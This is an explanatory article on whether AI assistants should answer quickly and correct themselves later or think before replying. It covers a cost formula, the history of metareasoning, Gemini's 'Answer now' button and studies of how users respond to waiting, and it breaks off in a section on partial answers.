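# Quick answers and later corrections: when an AI assistant should reply at once and when it should think first

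## The two designs and what each one risks

The language model behind a conversational AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can answer a question straight away, or it can first work through the problem in text that the user may never see. Developers can therefore have the assistant answer at once and correct itself later if more work turns up a mistake, or they can have it hold the answer until the work is finished. The first design spares users a wait but leaves some of them with a wrong answer in the meantime. The second prevents some of those wrong answers but makes every user wait, including those whose first answer would have been right.

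Suppose a user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. An assistant that replies at once may recommend walking because the distance is so short. If it keeps working on the question, it may work out that the car has to be there too, and it can then send a second message recommending driving. By then, the user may still be at home or may already have walked to the car wash without the car. An assistant that thinks first shows nothing for some seconds and then recommends driving, so the user loses only those seconds.

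Models do make this mistake. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, 20 times with no other instructions, and all 20 answers were wrong. When Jo told the model to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result before concluding, 85% of the answers were right. When Jo instead supplied facts about the car and where it was parked, only 30% were right. Jo attributes the improvement to the model having to state the goal, and therefore mention the car, before it settles on a conclusion. The percentages are rough because they come from 20 trials of one question, but the gap between 85% and 30% is too large to put down to chance.

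Reasoning first does not guarantee a right answer. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), used the same instruction with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the instruction on its own, the model gave 100 right answers out of 100. When the instruction was inside the longer prompts of a production system, the model gave 0 right answers out of 20 in one version and 6 out of 20 in another.

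### Turns, answers and corrections

A turn is one message in a conversation, from the user or the assistant. A quick answer is given with little or no reasoning beforehand and stays open to revision. A considered answer is given only after the model has finished reasoning. Considered answers usually come from a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate thought before its visible answer. Developers typically train such a model by rewarding it for good final results, as De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*.

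Considered answers still contain errors. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 questions modelled on the car wash question, each with an impossible premise hidden among details about distances, prices or schedules. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so in 23.8%. These figures don't show how often an assistant errs in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong reasoning model had got wrong and rewrote those it got right. When they asked again without the misleading task around the question, the models showed most of the knowledge they had seemed to lack. This is encouraging for later correction, since it suggests that a model often already has the knowledge needed to find its error.

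The usual measure of the wait is time to first token, the time between sending a message and seeing the first word or word fragment of the reply. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recommends this measure to customers whose products display a reply as the model writes it. SemiAnalysis' *Time to first token* explains that the measure includes time in a queue and the time the model needs to process the prompt, so even a quick answer involves some wait. An article by the software vendor Respan, *time to first token*, cites a comparison of 29 models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which the fastest began to reply after 0.4 seconds and the slowest after 159.2. Every model that took longer than 40 seconds was a leading model at a high reasoning setting.

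The timing of a model's correction matters more to the user than the fact that it corrected itself. If the model changes "walk" to "drive" in its hidden reasoning, the user never sees the wrong answer and only has to wait longer. If the reply opens with "walk" and changes to "drive" four sentences later, the user has the wrong answer until they reach the correction, and they never reach it if they stop after the first sentence. Wu and colleagues have a category for replies that raise the problem only after starting on the numbers, and they count these as strong failures.

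A deferred correction comes on a later turn, after the user has received the wrong answer as a complete message. The time between a wrong answer and its correction, during which the user may act on it, is the exposure window. There is no exposure window when the correction happens in hidden reasoning, and the window lasts seconds when the correction comes within the same visible reply. With a deferred correction, it may last minutes or days. In a product where the assistant writes only when the user has written, it lasts until the user comes back, and someone who has walked to the car wash has no particular reason to reopen the chat.

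### What each design costs

Whether to answer first depends on a few quantities, all expressed here in minutes of the user's time so that they can be compared. The values in the table are invented to show the arithmetic and don't describe any real product.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | error rate of the quick answer | 0.10 |
| q1 | error rate of the considered answer | 0.04 |
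| w | cost of waiting for the considered answer | 0.5 minutes |
| r | chance that the user reads and believes a correction before acting | 0.7 |
| k | cost to the user of taking in a correction | 0.5 minutes |
| H | loss from acting on an error | to find |

This comparison assumes that thinking removes errors and never adds any, and that the assistant that answers first then does the same thinking and ends up knowing just as much. Out of 100 questions, 90 get a right answer under either design. Another four end in an error under either design because the available thinking doesn't find it, and those errors do the same harm both ways. The designs differ only on the remaining six, which the quick answer gets wrong and the considered answer gets right.

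An assistant that holds back pays nothing on those six questions, but it charges the wait w on all 100. An assistant that answers first charges no wait. On each of the six it sends a correction, and with probability r the correction arrives in time and costs the user only k, the trouble of reading it and changing plans. With probability 1 − r the user has already acted, or does not believe the correction, and loses H. Answering first is therefore better when

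(q0 − q1) × [(1 − r)H + rk] < w.

With the invented values, q0 − q1 is 0.06, and dividing the half-minute wait by 0.06 gives 8.33 minutes. Subtracting rk (0.35) and dividing by 1 − r (0.3) gives a break-even H of about 27 minutes. If acting on a wrong answer loses the user less time than that, the assistant should answer at once. The break-even falls to about 10 minutes if only one correction in five arrives in time (r = 0.2), and to just over 8 if none does. At r = 0.9 it rises to almost 80. The case for answering first therefore depends mostly on r, which the assistant's designers only partly control. They can send the correction promptly and word it well, but the user decides when to act.

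The length of the wait matters about as much. If thinking takes five seconds instead of thirty, the break-even at r = 0.7 drops from 27 minutes to about three and a half, and there is little reason to answer at once. For the slowest model in the Artificial Analysis comparison, which takes 159 seconds, the break-even would be nearly two and a half hours.

The car wash example shows how much the decision depends on which questions go into the average error rates. Walking 100 metres and back takes two or three minutes, far below the 27-minute break-even, so an assistant with the invented error rates should answer at once. But on this question, Jo measured an error rate of 100% without the reasoning instruction and 15% with it. If those rates replace 0.10 and 0.04 and the other values stay the same, the break-even falls to about 48 seconds, and the assistant should think first. However, it cannot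 tell before doing any thinking that this is a question on which thinking first is worthwhile. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian describe the general problem that working out how much to deliberate also takes deliberation, and may be harder than the original problem. They propose looking for the program that does best over the whole range of situations it will meet, rather than the best amount of thought for each decision. For an assistant, that means setting a policy for a type of question, using error rates measured on that type.

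The closest published model to the formula is in Zellinger and Thomson's *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which adds up the money each answer costs to produce, its delay at a set price per second, and a set "price of error" if it is wrong. It has no term for a later correction. Setting r to zero in the formula leaves a comparison of (q0 − q1)H with w, which is essentially theirs except that they add the running cost. On difficult mathematics questions, with delay priced at $10 a minute, they found that reasoning models became the better choice once a mistake cost more than $10. When delay was free, the threshold was well under a dollar. These exact figures apply to 2025 models, but the paper's examples of real uses show how far apart H and w can be. It suggests more than $100 per error and about $1 per minute of delay for medical note-taking, and about $1 per error for search on a shopping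 site, where every extra tenth of a second drives customers away.

H is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson put the price of an error in medical diagnosis at $333, which they get by multiplying a typical malpractice payout, about $500,000, by the chance that a given diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit. This measures what the doctor or the hospital stands to lose. A patient whose cancer was missed would give a higher figure, so if a company sets its assistant's timing by its own liability, the assistant will answer too quickly from the patient's point of view.

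### Costs outside the formula

The formula ignores how the handling of one question affects the user's trust later. A user who has had several answers withdrawn may stop relying on the assistant, or may stop reading its corrections, which would lower r for every later question. Neither H nor k includes this loss, which could affect conversations weeks later.

Thinking can also add errors, contrary to the assumption above, because a model can reason its way from a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose the drop from ten errors to four comes from eight repairs and two new mistakes, and users believe false corrections as readily as true ones. The break-even H then moves only from 27 minutes to about 26, because an assistant that thinks first makes the same two new mistakes. But the assistant that answers at once now sends ten corrections per 100 questions instead of six, and two of the ten replace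 a right answer with a wrong one. Users who notice will trust the other eight less.

Designers may hope to reduce these risks by marking the quick answer as provisional. Some users may then wait until the assistant confirms the answer, which protects them from the error but removes the saving of w. Others may ignore the label and behave as they would have without it. The formula doesn't distinguish between these users because it uses fixed values for r and w.

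### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists faced the same choice with robots and medical software in the 1980s. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) imagined a robot beside a conveyor belt, with a partition blocking part of its view. Objects emerge from behind the partition at irregular intervals, and the robot must classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but an answer that comes after the object has gone is useless. Dean and Boddy proposed "anytime algorithms", which a controller can stop at any moment and still get an answer, and whose answers improve in a regular way with time. They contrasted these with procedures that produce nothing until a fixed moment and then give the complete answer, which is roughly how a considered answer works. Such all-or-nothing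 procedures do well when the time available hardly varies, but badly when it varies a lot.

A quick answer followed by corrections resembles an anytime algorithm, except that the user sees the early guess and may act on it while the model is still improving it. The robot acts only once, on the best guess it has when time runs out, so the guesses it discarded have no effect on the belt. Dean and Boddy's argument supports always having an answer ready, but it does not by itself support showing that answer to the user.

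The other root is the value of computation, which is the improvement in a decision that some further thinking can be expected to bring, minus the cost of that thinking. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the treatment of thinking as a decision in its own right to work by Matheson in 1968, which borrowed from Howard's theory of the value of information. In De Sabbata and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, the definition is

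VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a′ | b′) − max U(a | b)] − cost(c).

Here b is what the system believes now, c is a computation that would change those beliefs to b′, and each maximum is the expected value of the best action, a or a′, given the beliefs at that point. When no available computation has a positive value, the system should stop thinking and act.

The decision formula for assistants is a case of this, with one change. In the standard account, a system that acts without thinking loses the chance to think. An assistant can still think after it has answered, so thinking first helps only by preventing harm that a later correction would not. With the invented figures and a loss of 27 minutes, thinking first saves an average of 1.6 minutes per question if no correction ever follows. If seven corrections in ten arrive in time, it saves about half a minute, which is no more than the user spends waiting.

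Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) separated the value of a result from the loss caused by delay in getting it. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applied the idea to a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. The software can recommend at once whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator, or it can keep reasoning first. If she is in respiratory failure, delay risks cardiac arrest. If she is not, she may be hard to wean from a ventilator she didn't need, and the long hospital stay exposes her to pneumonia. Here w reflects danger to the patient rather than impatience, and a correction after the doctors have acted comes too late to spare her the risk, so both a quick answer and a slow one can do serious harm.

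Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the idea could work in practice. Their program for the board game Othello chose each step of its search by the estimated value of taking it. It soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions.

De Sabbata and colleagues applied the same calculation to language models. They had two small models write several chains of reasoning for each question, and scored each chain by how much it raised the probability of the right answer, minus a penalty for its length. They then trained the models on the chains that scored above average for their question. The trained models wrote 23% to 32% less than models trained by an earlier method based only on whether the answer was right, and were generally slightly more accurate. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes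 an agent that explicitly decides which further computation is worth doing. With three leading models, it did better than direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. De Sabbata and colleagues measure the burden of thinking in tokens, but someone waiting to hear whether to take the car is affected by the wait and whatever happens during it.

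## Thinking longer before a single answer: what it gains and what the wait costs

In January 2026 Google added an "Answer now" button to the app for Gemini, its AI assistant. The button appears while one of Gemini's slower models is thinking, and tapping it stops the thinking and gives the user an answer straight away. The thinking that might have found a mistake has ended, so the user doesn't get the later correction that is supposed to make quick answers safer.

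Accounts differ on which model writes this answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds "Answer Now" Button To Gemini App* (2026) quotes a post by Josh Woodward, the Google vice president responsible for Gemini, who wrote that the answer comes from 3 Flash, a faster model. Android Central's *Gemini is rolling out a new button* reports that the button keeps the model the user chose, and that only an older "Skip" button forced a switch to another model. Storyboard18's *Google adds 'Answer Now' button to Gemini for faster AI responses* attributes this second account to Google as well. Woodward's post is the better evidence because it names the model and comes directly from the person in charge. The same model can draw on the reasoning it has already written, but Flash may have only the question to go on, in which case the user gains nothing from the seconds already spent waiting.

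Someone deciding whether to tap the button knows how urgent the matter is and roughly how bad a mistake would be, but not how much the remaining thinking would improve the answer. For example, a user standing beside the car with the keys in hand can't tell that the car wash question is a trick question.

Google has also kept changing how users set the thinking time in advance. Until July 2026, the Gemini menu listed a Standard and an Extended level. Google then removed Standard, which was already the default, and left a single Extended Thinking option, according to *Google rolls out Gemini app updates* (Mukherjee, 2026). In October, Google began replacing that option with Low, Medium and High, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026). ChatGPT has had an automatic selector that switches between fast and deep-thinking models, according to Android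 Authority's report on the Skip button. An automatic selector spares users a decision they are badly placed to make, but it has to estimate how hard the question is, and it usually has little information about how serious a mistake would be.

OpenAI has also treated the harm a mistake could do as a reason for ChatGPT to think longer. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. A careless reply can harm a person in distress even if the question is simple, so a rule based only on difficulty would miss such cases.

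How much a wait bothers a user depends partly on what they can do in the meantime. Twenty seconds with a blocked phone may well bother them more than three minutes spent on something else. Gemini's Deep Think mode, meant for hard problems in science and engineering, generally takes a few minutes, but according to Google's *Release-opmerkingen* (2026) the app notifies the user when the response is ready. The ordinary Gemini overlay on Android phones has kept people from using the phone for anything else while Gemini works. Gangwar (2026), in *Gemini could finally let you use your phone while it thinks*, found an unreleased version that shrinks out of the way.

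### Using a quick draft to decide whether to think

An assistant can't know before thinking whether a question deserves thought, but it can write a quick answer, keep it hidden and look for signs that the answer is unreliable. *When to Think Deeply* (He and Feng, 2026) calls this inhibitory deliberation, after the way people hold back a first impulse when a task calls for more care.

In their system, a fast model first writes a bare final answer, about five tokens long on average (a token is a word or word fragment). The system then collects evidence about this draft: how probable the model found its own words, how far its first choice at each step was ahead of its second, whether the draft contains exactly one readable answer, and whether it repeats itself or breaks off. A separate program, the controller, takes in the question, the draft and the evidence. It predicts how much a slow answer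 would improve on the draft and how much the slow reasoning would cost, and combines the two in a score:

S = ΔQ − λC.

Here ΔQ is the predicted improvement, C is the predicted cost, which grows with the number of tokens, and λ sets how much the cost counts. If the score S reaches a fixed threshold, the system discards the draft and a slow reasoning model answers the question from scratch. Otherwise the system sends the draft to the user. The score leaves out the cost of writing the draft because the draft has already been written.

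He and Feng trained the controller by running both models on the same mathematics problems and checking both answers against the known solution. They used 2,000 further problems to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test the system, half of them school-level word problems and half harder ones. The controller held back 410 drafts, or 8.2%, and accuracy rose from 47.90% to 48.92%. For comparison, He and Feng sent the same number of problems to the slow model, chosen either at random or by one of two simple measures of the fast model's confidence. Their percentages imply the following counts.

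| Selection of the 410 problems | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts spoiled | Accuracy on all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 55 | 112 | 46.76% |
| Smallest lead of first choice over second | 47 | 50 | 47.84% |
| Lowest average probability | 87 | 71 | 48.22% |
| He and Feng's controller | 111 | 60 | 48.92% |

With random selection, slow thinking spoiled twice as many answers as it corrected, probably because the slow model was the weaker of the two on these problems. The random sample implies that it got only about a third of them right, against 48% for the fast model, which specializes in mathematics. So the experiment tests how well a controller can choose between two small models, and is weaker evidence of how much one model gains by thinking longer. The controller's picks did far better than chance, which supports the idea that a draft contains useful information about whether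 to think.

The improvement was small, and each draft the controller held back led to about 6,300 tokens of slow reasoning. On He and Feng's measure, which penalizes token use, releasing every draft scored slightly better than using the controller (0.479 against 0.473). On the easier problems, the controller did no better than the simple rule of holding back the least probable drafts (60.96% against 61.04%). Its advantage came from the harder half, where it raised accuracy from 35.60% to 36.88%, while the simple rule lowered it slightly.

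With this arrangement, 92 users in 100 get an answer at once and the other eight wait. Users never see the drafts that the controller rejects, or any errors in them. But the system does no further work on the drafts it releases, and these account for at least 2,255 of the 2,554 wrong final answers in the test. An assistant that kept thinking after releasing a draft could still catch some of those errors.

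### What the last part of the thinking is worth

Reasoning models often reach an answer early and then spend a long time checking it. If the checking rarely changed the answer, an assistant could stop as soon as its answer settled, and the case for an "Answer now" button would be strong. Vitenko (2026) tested this in *VERS* with Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on 387 mathematics questions. Nearly all were school word problems, and many were questions the model often got wrong.

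Vitenko made the model give its current answer at every paragraph break in its thinking. Vitenko treated the answer as settled when four in a row agreed, typically after about 540 tokens. The model then continued from exactly that point in several different ways.

| What happened once the answer had settled | Accuracy | Further thinking (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% | 0 |
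| Stop thinking and write an answer | 49.4% | 0 |
| Keep thinking as normal | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| Keep thinking with fewer checks | 53.0% | 588 |

Returning the settled answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with normal thinking. Ending the thinking there and letting the model write an answer lowered it by 3.9 points (margin of error 0.5 to 7.3). The ten-point gap probably arises because writing an answer lets the model go through the steps again. An "Answer now" button that kept the same model would resemble the second method, so on these figures, tapping it once the answer has settled would mean about four fewer correct answers in 100. At 100 tokens a second, stopping early would save 24 seconds. If no correction followed, waiting those 24 seconds would be worthwhile once an error lost the user more than about ten minutes.

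The last row of the table comes from the method that gives the paper its name. Vitenko trained one model to describe Qwen's internal state in words and another to turn such descriptions back into internal states. At 35 points where Qwen was about to doubt itself, Vitenko replaced the predicted doubt in the description with a plain continuation of the solution. Vitenko then averaged the resulting changes in internal state into a single adjustment and added it to Qwen's state at paragraph breaks. This cut the later thinking by three quarters. Accuracy changed by only 0.3 points, though the data are also consistent with a loss of up to three points.

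The same adjustment hurt performance more on harder problems. On a standard set of 500 competition-style problems, the loss grew from nothing at the easiest of five levels to 8.2 points at the hardest. On 128 problems from actual competitions, four models from the same family, the largest more than 100 times the size of the smallest, lost between 3.2 and 7.0 points. This pattern is what one would expect if more of the checks are needed on hard problems, but Vitenko's tests can't rule out that the adjustment harms reasoning in some other way.

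Another way to stop early is to end the thinking once the model is confident in its answer. Vitenko ran DEER, a method that has the model try a short answer whenever it is about to reconsider and ends the thinking if its confidence in that answer exceeds 95%. On 400 problems, DEER saved 38% of the tokens and lost 2.9 points of accuracy, so the model was sometimes confident in an answer that more thinking would have corrected.

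### When more thinking does not help

Most individual checks don't change whether the model's answer is right. Vitenko labelled 43,539 checks in 1,000 chains of reasoning by making the model give its answer just before and just after each one. The answer was right both times in 41% of cases and wrong both times in 56%. Checks corrected 769 answers, or 3.1% of those that were wrong beforehand, and spoiled 520, or 2.8% of those that were right. These figures may understate the value of checking, since a check that leaves the current answer unchanged can still prevent a later mistake.

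Keeping only the useful checks would help, but Vitenko could not do it. A detector trained on the model's internal state was fairly good at ranking the paragraph breaks where a useful check was about to begin above the others. But only about one break in 200 was followed by a useful check, so most of the detector's alarms were false. When Vitenko used it to choose where to leave the model's checking alone, accuracy was 86.75%, compared with 87.75% when the software chose at random, a difference small enough to be chance. The detector also saved fewer tokens than random selection. Users are unlikely to do better with a button, since they see even less of what the model is doing.

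Vitenko also reversed the adjustment to make the model doubt itself more. Outputs that were 35% or 73% longer were no more accurate than normal ones. At full strength, the reversed adjustment more than tripled output length and lowered accuracy by five points. More than half of these outputs hit the length limit, and Vitenko counted those as wrong, so much of the drop came from cases where a user would wait the longest and get no answer.

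On easy questions, developers can shorten the thinking with almost no loss of accuracy. Vitenko told the model to solve problems concisely and avoid repeating itself, which cut token use by 35% on 1,319 school word problems with no detectable change in accuracy. On the 322 of these problems that the model found harder or that earlier experiments had used, accuracy rose by 2.6 points, though the true gain could be close to zero. On the 500 competition-style problems, the same instruction lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. These figures come from one small model, but a developer can run the same comparison on any type of question before deciding how long users should wait for an answer.

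### What users make of the wait

The best evidence on how people respond to the wait comes from *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, November 2026). The study used records from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous AI models a question, read the answers side by side and can vote for the better one. Comparing fast and slow answers is normally difficult because hard questions produce slow answers and the strongest models are often slow too. Two accidents in how the site ran let Chen and colleagues separate the time an answer took from its content.

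The first was a random draw. From March 2026 the site saved money by storing answers and reusing some of them. When a visitor asked a question that the same model had recently answered, the software chose at random whether to replay a stored answer or have the model write a fresh one, which appeared on screen as the model produced it. The developers had meant replays to appear gradually too, but a fault shortened the pauses. A typical replay took 0.3 seconds, while a typical fresh answer to the same set of questions took 4.3 seconds.

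Replayed answers, which filled the screen at once, did much worse than fresh answers, which visitors watched unfold. If people valued speed or judged only the words, replays should have done at least as well. Among 1,005 votes that picked a winner, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also compared 265 stored texts that had received such votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of their votes when fresh and 29% when replayed.

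Voters explained these choices as if the replayed text were worse, although the words were identical. When a text was a replay, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The contrast with a fresh answer still appearing on the other side of the screen accounts for only part of the penalty, because replays also drew fewer thumbs-up than usual when both answers were replays.

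The result applies to text that appears all at once. A quick answer that a model writes from scratch still appears word by word, and Chen and colleagues did not compare brief answers with carefully considered ones. The lottery also covered only questions that several people had asked in the same form, such as the capital of France, and ten questions made up 62% of the eligible answers. Still, the result gives developers a reason to be careful with instant replies. If users think less of an answer because it arrived instantly, some will doubt correct answers and lose time checking them. The same doubt would make wrong answers less dangerous, since fewer people would act on them.

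The second accident was congestion. When a model's provider was busy, all of that model's answers slowed down, whatever the question. Chen and colleagues compared answers from the same models on busy and quiet days, across 324,029 conversations between February 2025 and May 2026. An answer that took longer than usual for its length did not win detectably more or fewer votes. The estimated effect of doubling the wait ranges from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, so if people favored slower answers, the effect was small.

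Each doubling of the wait did lower the share of visitors who asked a second question, by about 1.3 percentage points from a base of 23%. Nearly all of this loss came from the longest waits. Where the typical wait was between 10 and 40 seconds, visitors continued at almost the same rate as after the fastest answers. The rate was 0.9 points lower at around 55 seconds and 3.6 points lower at around 111 seconds. These results suggest that half a minute of thinking has little effect on whether people continue, at least on a comparison site, where visitors have come to test models and may be more patient than most users.

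Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT models through a free website. Across 4.4 million replies, slower ones again led fewer people to continue. Replies in WildChat were much faster, typically taking six seconds, and most of the drop appeared as soon as a reply fell outside the fastest tenth. This suggests that people who expect an instant reply notice even a short delay. In both collections, though, some users may have stopped because the answer was all they needed.

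### Why a pause can still make an answer seem better

A controlled experiment, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its 240 participants each did three tasks with a chatbot. Half had writing tasks, such as producing a slogan, and half had advice tasks, such as weighing a promotion against a new job. The researchers made each participant wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every reply. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20, and less useful than people who waited 9. Many took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though some who waited longer grew frustrated or began to doubt that it was reliable.

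Both findings can be true because the studies varied different parts of the wait. Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, after which the text always appeared at 25 tokens a second. Congestion on compar:IA lengthened the entire wait for the last word, including the time spent writing the answer. The site also shows neither answer until both models have begun, so a late start by one model delays both answers equally. If the pause made answers look thoughtful, it would therefore have helped both, and the effect could not have shown up in the votes.

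Each person in the experiment experienced only one delay and rated the replies without seeing alternatives, whereas compar:IA's visitors chose between two answers on the same screen. Tan and colleagues found no effect of the delay on how people used the chatbot, but their participants had tasks to complete. Visitors to compar:IA were free to leave, and more of them left after long waits.

The experiment gives developers little reason to add pauses. GPT-4o wrote all the replies and the delay was artificial, so the higher ratings did not reflect better answers. The effect could even be harmful when an assistant does think first, because if a pause makes an answer seem more thoughtful, users may be slower to question it when it is wrong.

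The text a chatbot shows during the wait can also affect how people rate it. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a bad habit and with a difficult feeling. For some participants, a panel displayed the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before the reply. The text was about emotional support in one version and expert knowledge in another. The instructions that produced the replies were the same throughout. The supportive text raised ratings of empathy from 46 to 56 out of 100 compared with no panel, and also made the chatbot seem warmer. The expert text raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72. Neither had a significant effect on how competent people found the chatbot.

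The group without a panel also had no five-second wait, so some of the improvement could have come from the pause. But the two versions of the panel lasted equally long and had different effects, so the wording must have mattered. Cox and colleagues had asked the model to describe its values and intentions, so none of the text recorded how it reached its answer. Participants trusted the chatbot more after reading a statement that it would rely on solid evidence, so a thinking display can raise trust without making the answer any more reliable. The supportive text also led some people to expect a more personal reply, and they were disappointed. The delay irritated one participant.

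People seem less patient in spoken conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) found that delays beyond four seconds made the experience worse.

### How many users would see a later correction

Follow-up questions also matter because, if the assistant can't write first, only people who send another message will see a deferred correction. On compar:IA, visitors asked a second question in 22% of conversations. In the WildChat records, users wrote again after 17.6% of first replies. The figure was about 9% among the visitors who asked the short, frequently repeated questions in the replay lottery. These visitors may be the most likely to get a quick answer, because their questions look easy.

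So if a correction has to wait for the user's next message, about four users in five will never see it after a first answer. Those who do return may already have acted, so 20% is a generous estimate of r, the chance that a correction succeeds. At that value, the break-even loss in the earlier example was about ten minutes. The share of users who return could be somewhat higher or lower after a wrong answer, because some will come back when it doesn't work and others will leave satisfied with an answer that only looks right.

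Users are much more likely to write again once a conversation is under way. WildChat users wrote again after 73.5% of later replies, and compar:IA visitors who had already asked a second question asked another about half the time. An assistant could therefore answer more freely in the middle of a long exchange than at the start, when the user may be about to leave. Answering faster would keep only a few more people in the conversation, since halving the wait raises the share who ask a second question by little more than one percentage point. A notification like the one Deep Think sends when its work is ready could reach users who have left the chat, but it would help only if they read it before acting on the answer.

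## Starting a written answer before the thinking is done

An assistant can also start replying before the model has worked out the whole answer. This gives the user something to read while the model keeps thinking. But the early part may turn out to be wrong, and the rest of the reply then has to account for the error. Researchers have tried opening with either the first few words of the answer or a plan for reaching it. In another approach, the model thinks while the user is still typing and shows nothing early.

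### A few words from a watch

Smartwatches and smart glasses cannot keep even a small language model running, so their assistants depend on a model in a data centre, where the network and the queue can add several seconds. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hides this delay by splitting the answer between two models. A micro language model on the device writes the first four to eight words, and a cloud model continues the answer. The micro model has 8 to 30 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while the largest cloud model in the tests has 235 billion. The first four words took 55 milliseconds on a small computer board standing in for a watch.

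The device shows those words before the cloud model can check them, so it cannot take them back, and the user has probably read a mistake by the time the cloud model finds it. In speculative decoding, an established way of speeding up language models, a small model also drafts words for a large one, but the user sees a word only after the large model has approved it. That check requires a trip to the data centre and back, and Cheng and colleagues wanted to hide that delay.

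The cloud model receives the user's question and the opener. Without instructions, it would treat the opener as a finished message and respond to it, so it is instructed to write only what comes next, to complete any unfinished sentence, and not to repeat or judge the opener. For a question about Vincent van Gogh, the micro model wrote "Vincent van Gogh was a significant figure in" and the cloud model continued with "the development of modern art". But when the micro model stopped after "Vincent van Gogh was", the cloud model restarted the sentence and repeated those four words.

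Cheng and colleagues designed three ways to recover from a bad opener. They show all three on a question about TFLite Micro, software for running AI on tiny chips. The micro model had begun to describe TFLite Micro as a company.

- **Explicit correction:** the cloud model starts a new line with "Correction:" and gives the right fact, in this case that TFLite Micro is not a company.
- **Natural recovery:** the cloud model changes course in one short sentence, as a speaker might. Here it wrote "Wait, that's not right" and then explained what the software is.
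- **Humorous recovery:** the cloud model treats the mistake as a deliberate joke. It finished the false sentence with a line about sensors for interplanetary spacecraft, and then added "just kidding".

The cloud model corrected 3.7% of four-word openers, 8.4% of eight-word openers and 16.4% of sixteen-word openers. Short openers need fewer corrections partly because they tend to stop before the answer. When the question was Seattle's population, the micro model's eight-word opener reached only the city's name, and the cloud model supplied the figure of 749,000. The micro model's sixteen-word opener gave the population as 37 million. A short opener is less safe when the answer is also short. If a user asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash, a four-word opener can wrongly recommend walking. The share of misleading openers may be higher than these percentages, which count only the openers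 that the cloud model corrected.

### What 15 volunteers preferred

The researchers asked 15 unpaid volunteers from their institution and the surrounding area to compare answers. In 150 comparisons, the volunteers saw no difference 74 times, preferred the joint answer 42 times and preferred the cloud model's own answer 34 times. Chance could easily produce the gap between 42 and 34. When the volunteers ranked the three kinds of recovery, natural recovery came first, humor did well and explicit correction came last.

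Fifteen people are too few to show which type of recovery users in general prefer. If 11 of them had favored natural recovery, for example, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 92%. The ranking also measures only which text people liked, and people can like a text without learning the right fact from it.

The ranking also doesn't show that people want errors hidden. The natural recoveries printed in the paper mark the mistake quite clearly, even though the model was instructed to avoid blunt negation. Some of the explicit ones are clumsy. One, after a false start about the size of Seattle's Space Needle, reads "Correction: The age of the Space Needle is determined by its construction date." The volunteers may simply have preferred a friendly correction to a stiff one.

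If the reply changes direction without marking the change, a reader who skims may remember the wrong half, and users can't learn how often the device makes mistakes. Humor is also slightly deceptive, because it presents an error as intentional. In the Space Needle example, the joke was immediately followed by a new error, an age that was one year too high. An openly marked correction may reduce trust somewhat, an effect other experiments have measured directly, but the user can see which statement to rely on. Cheng and colleagues make explicit correction the default and recommend it where accuracy matters most.

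An early start can also point the answer in a harmful direction. Of 80 requests that an assistant should refuse, the micro model refused 31 by itself. The cloud model made 33 of the other 49 replies harmless but failed to do so for the remaining 16. Without a result for the cloud model answering alone, it is unclear how many of those 16 failures the opener caused.

People read about four words a second, so eight words cover two seconds. That is enough to hide the delay from a slow connection, but not the time a reasoning model spends thinking. Covering 24 seconds of thought would take nearly 100 words, and the correction rate had already doubled between eight words and sixteen.

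### Partial answers along the way

When the wait is longer, the early text should be useful by itself. Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models to alternate between hidden thinking and short visible conclusions. For example, if a question depends on two facts, the model can show the first as soon as it finds it. The first conclusion appeared about 17% of the way through the response, compared with about 90% for models that did all their thinking first.

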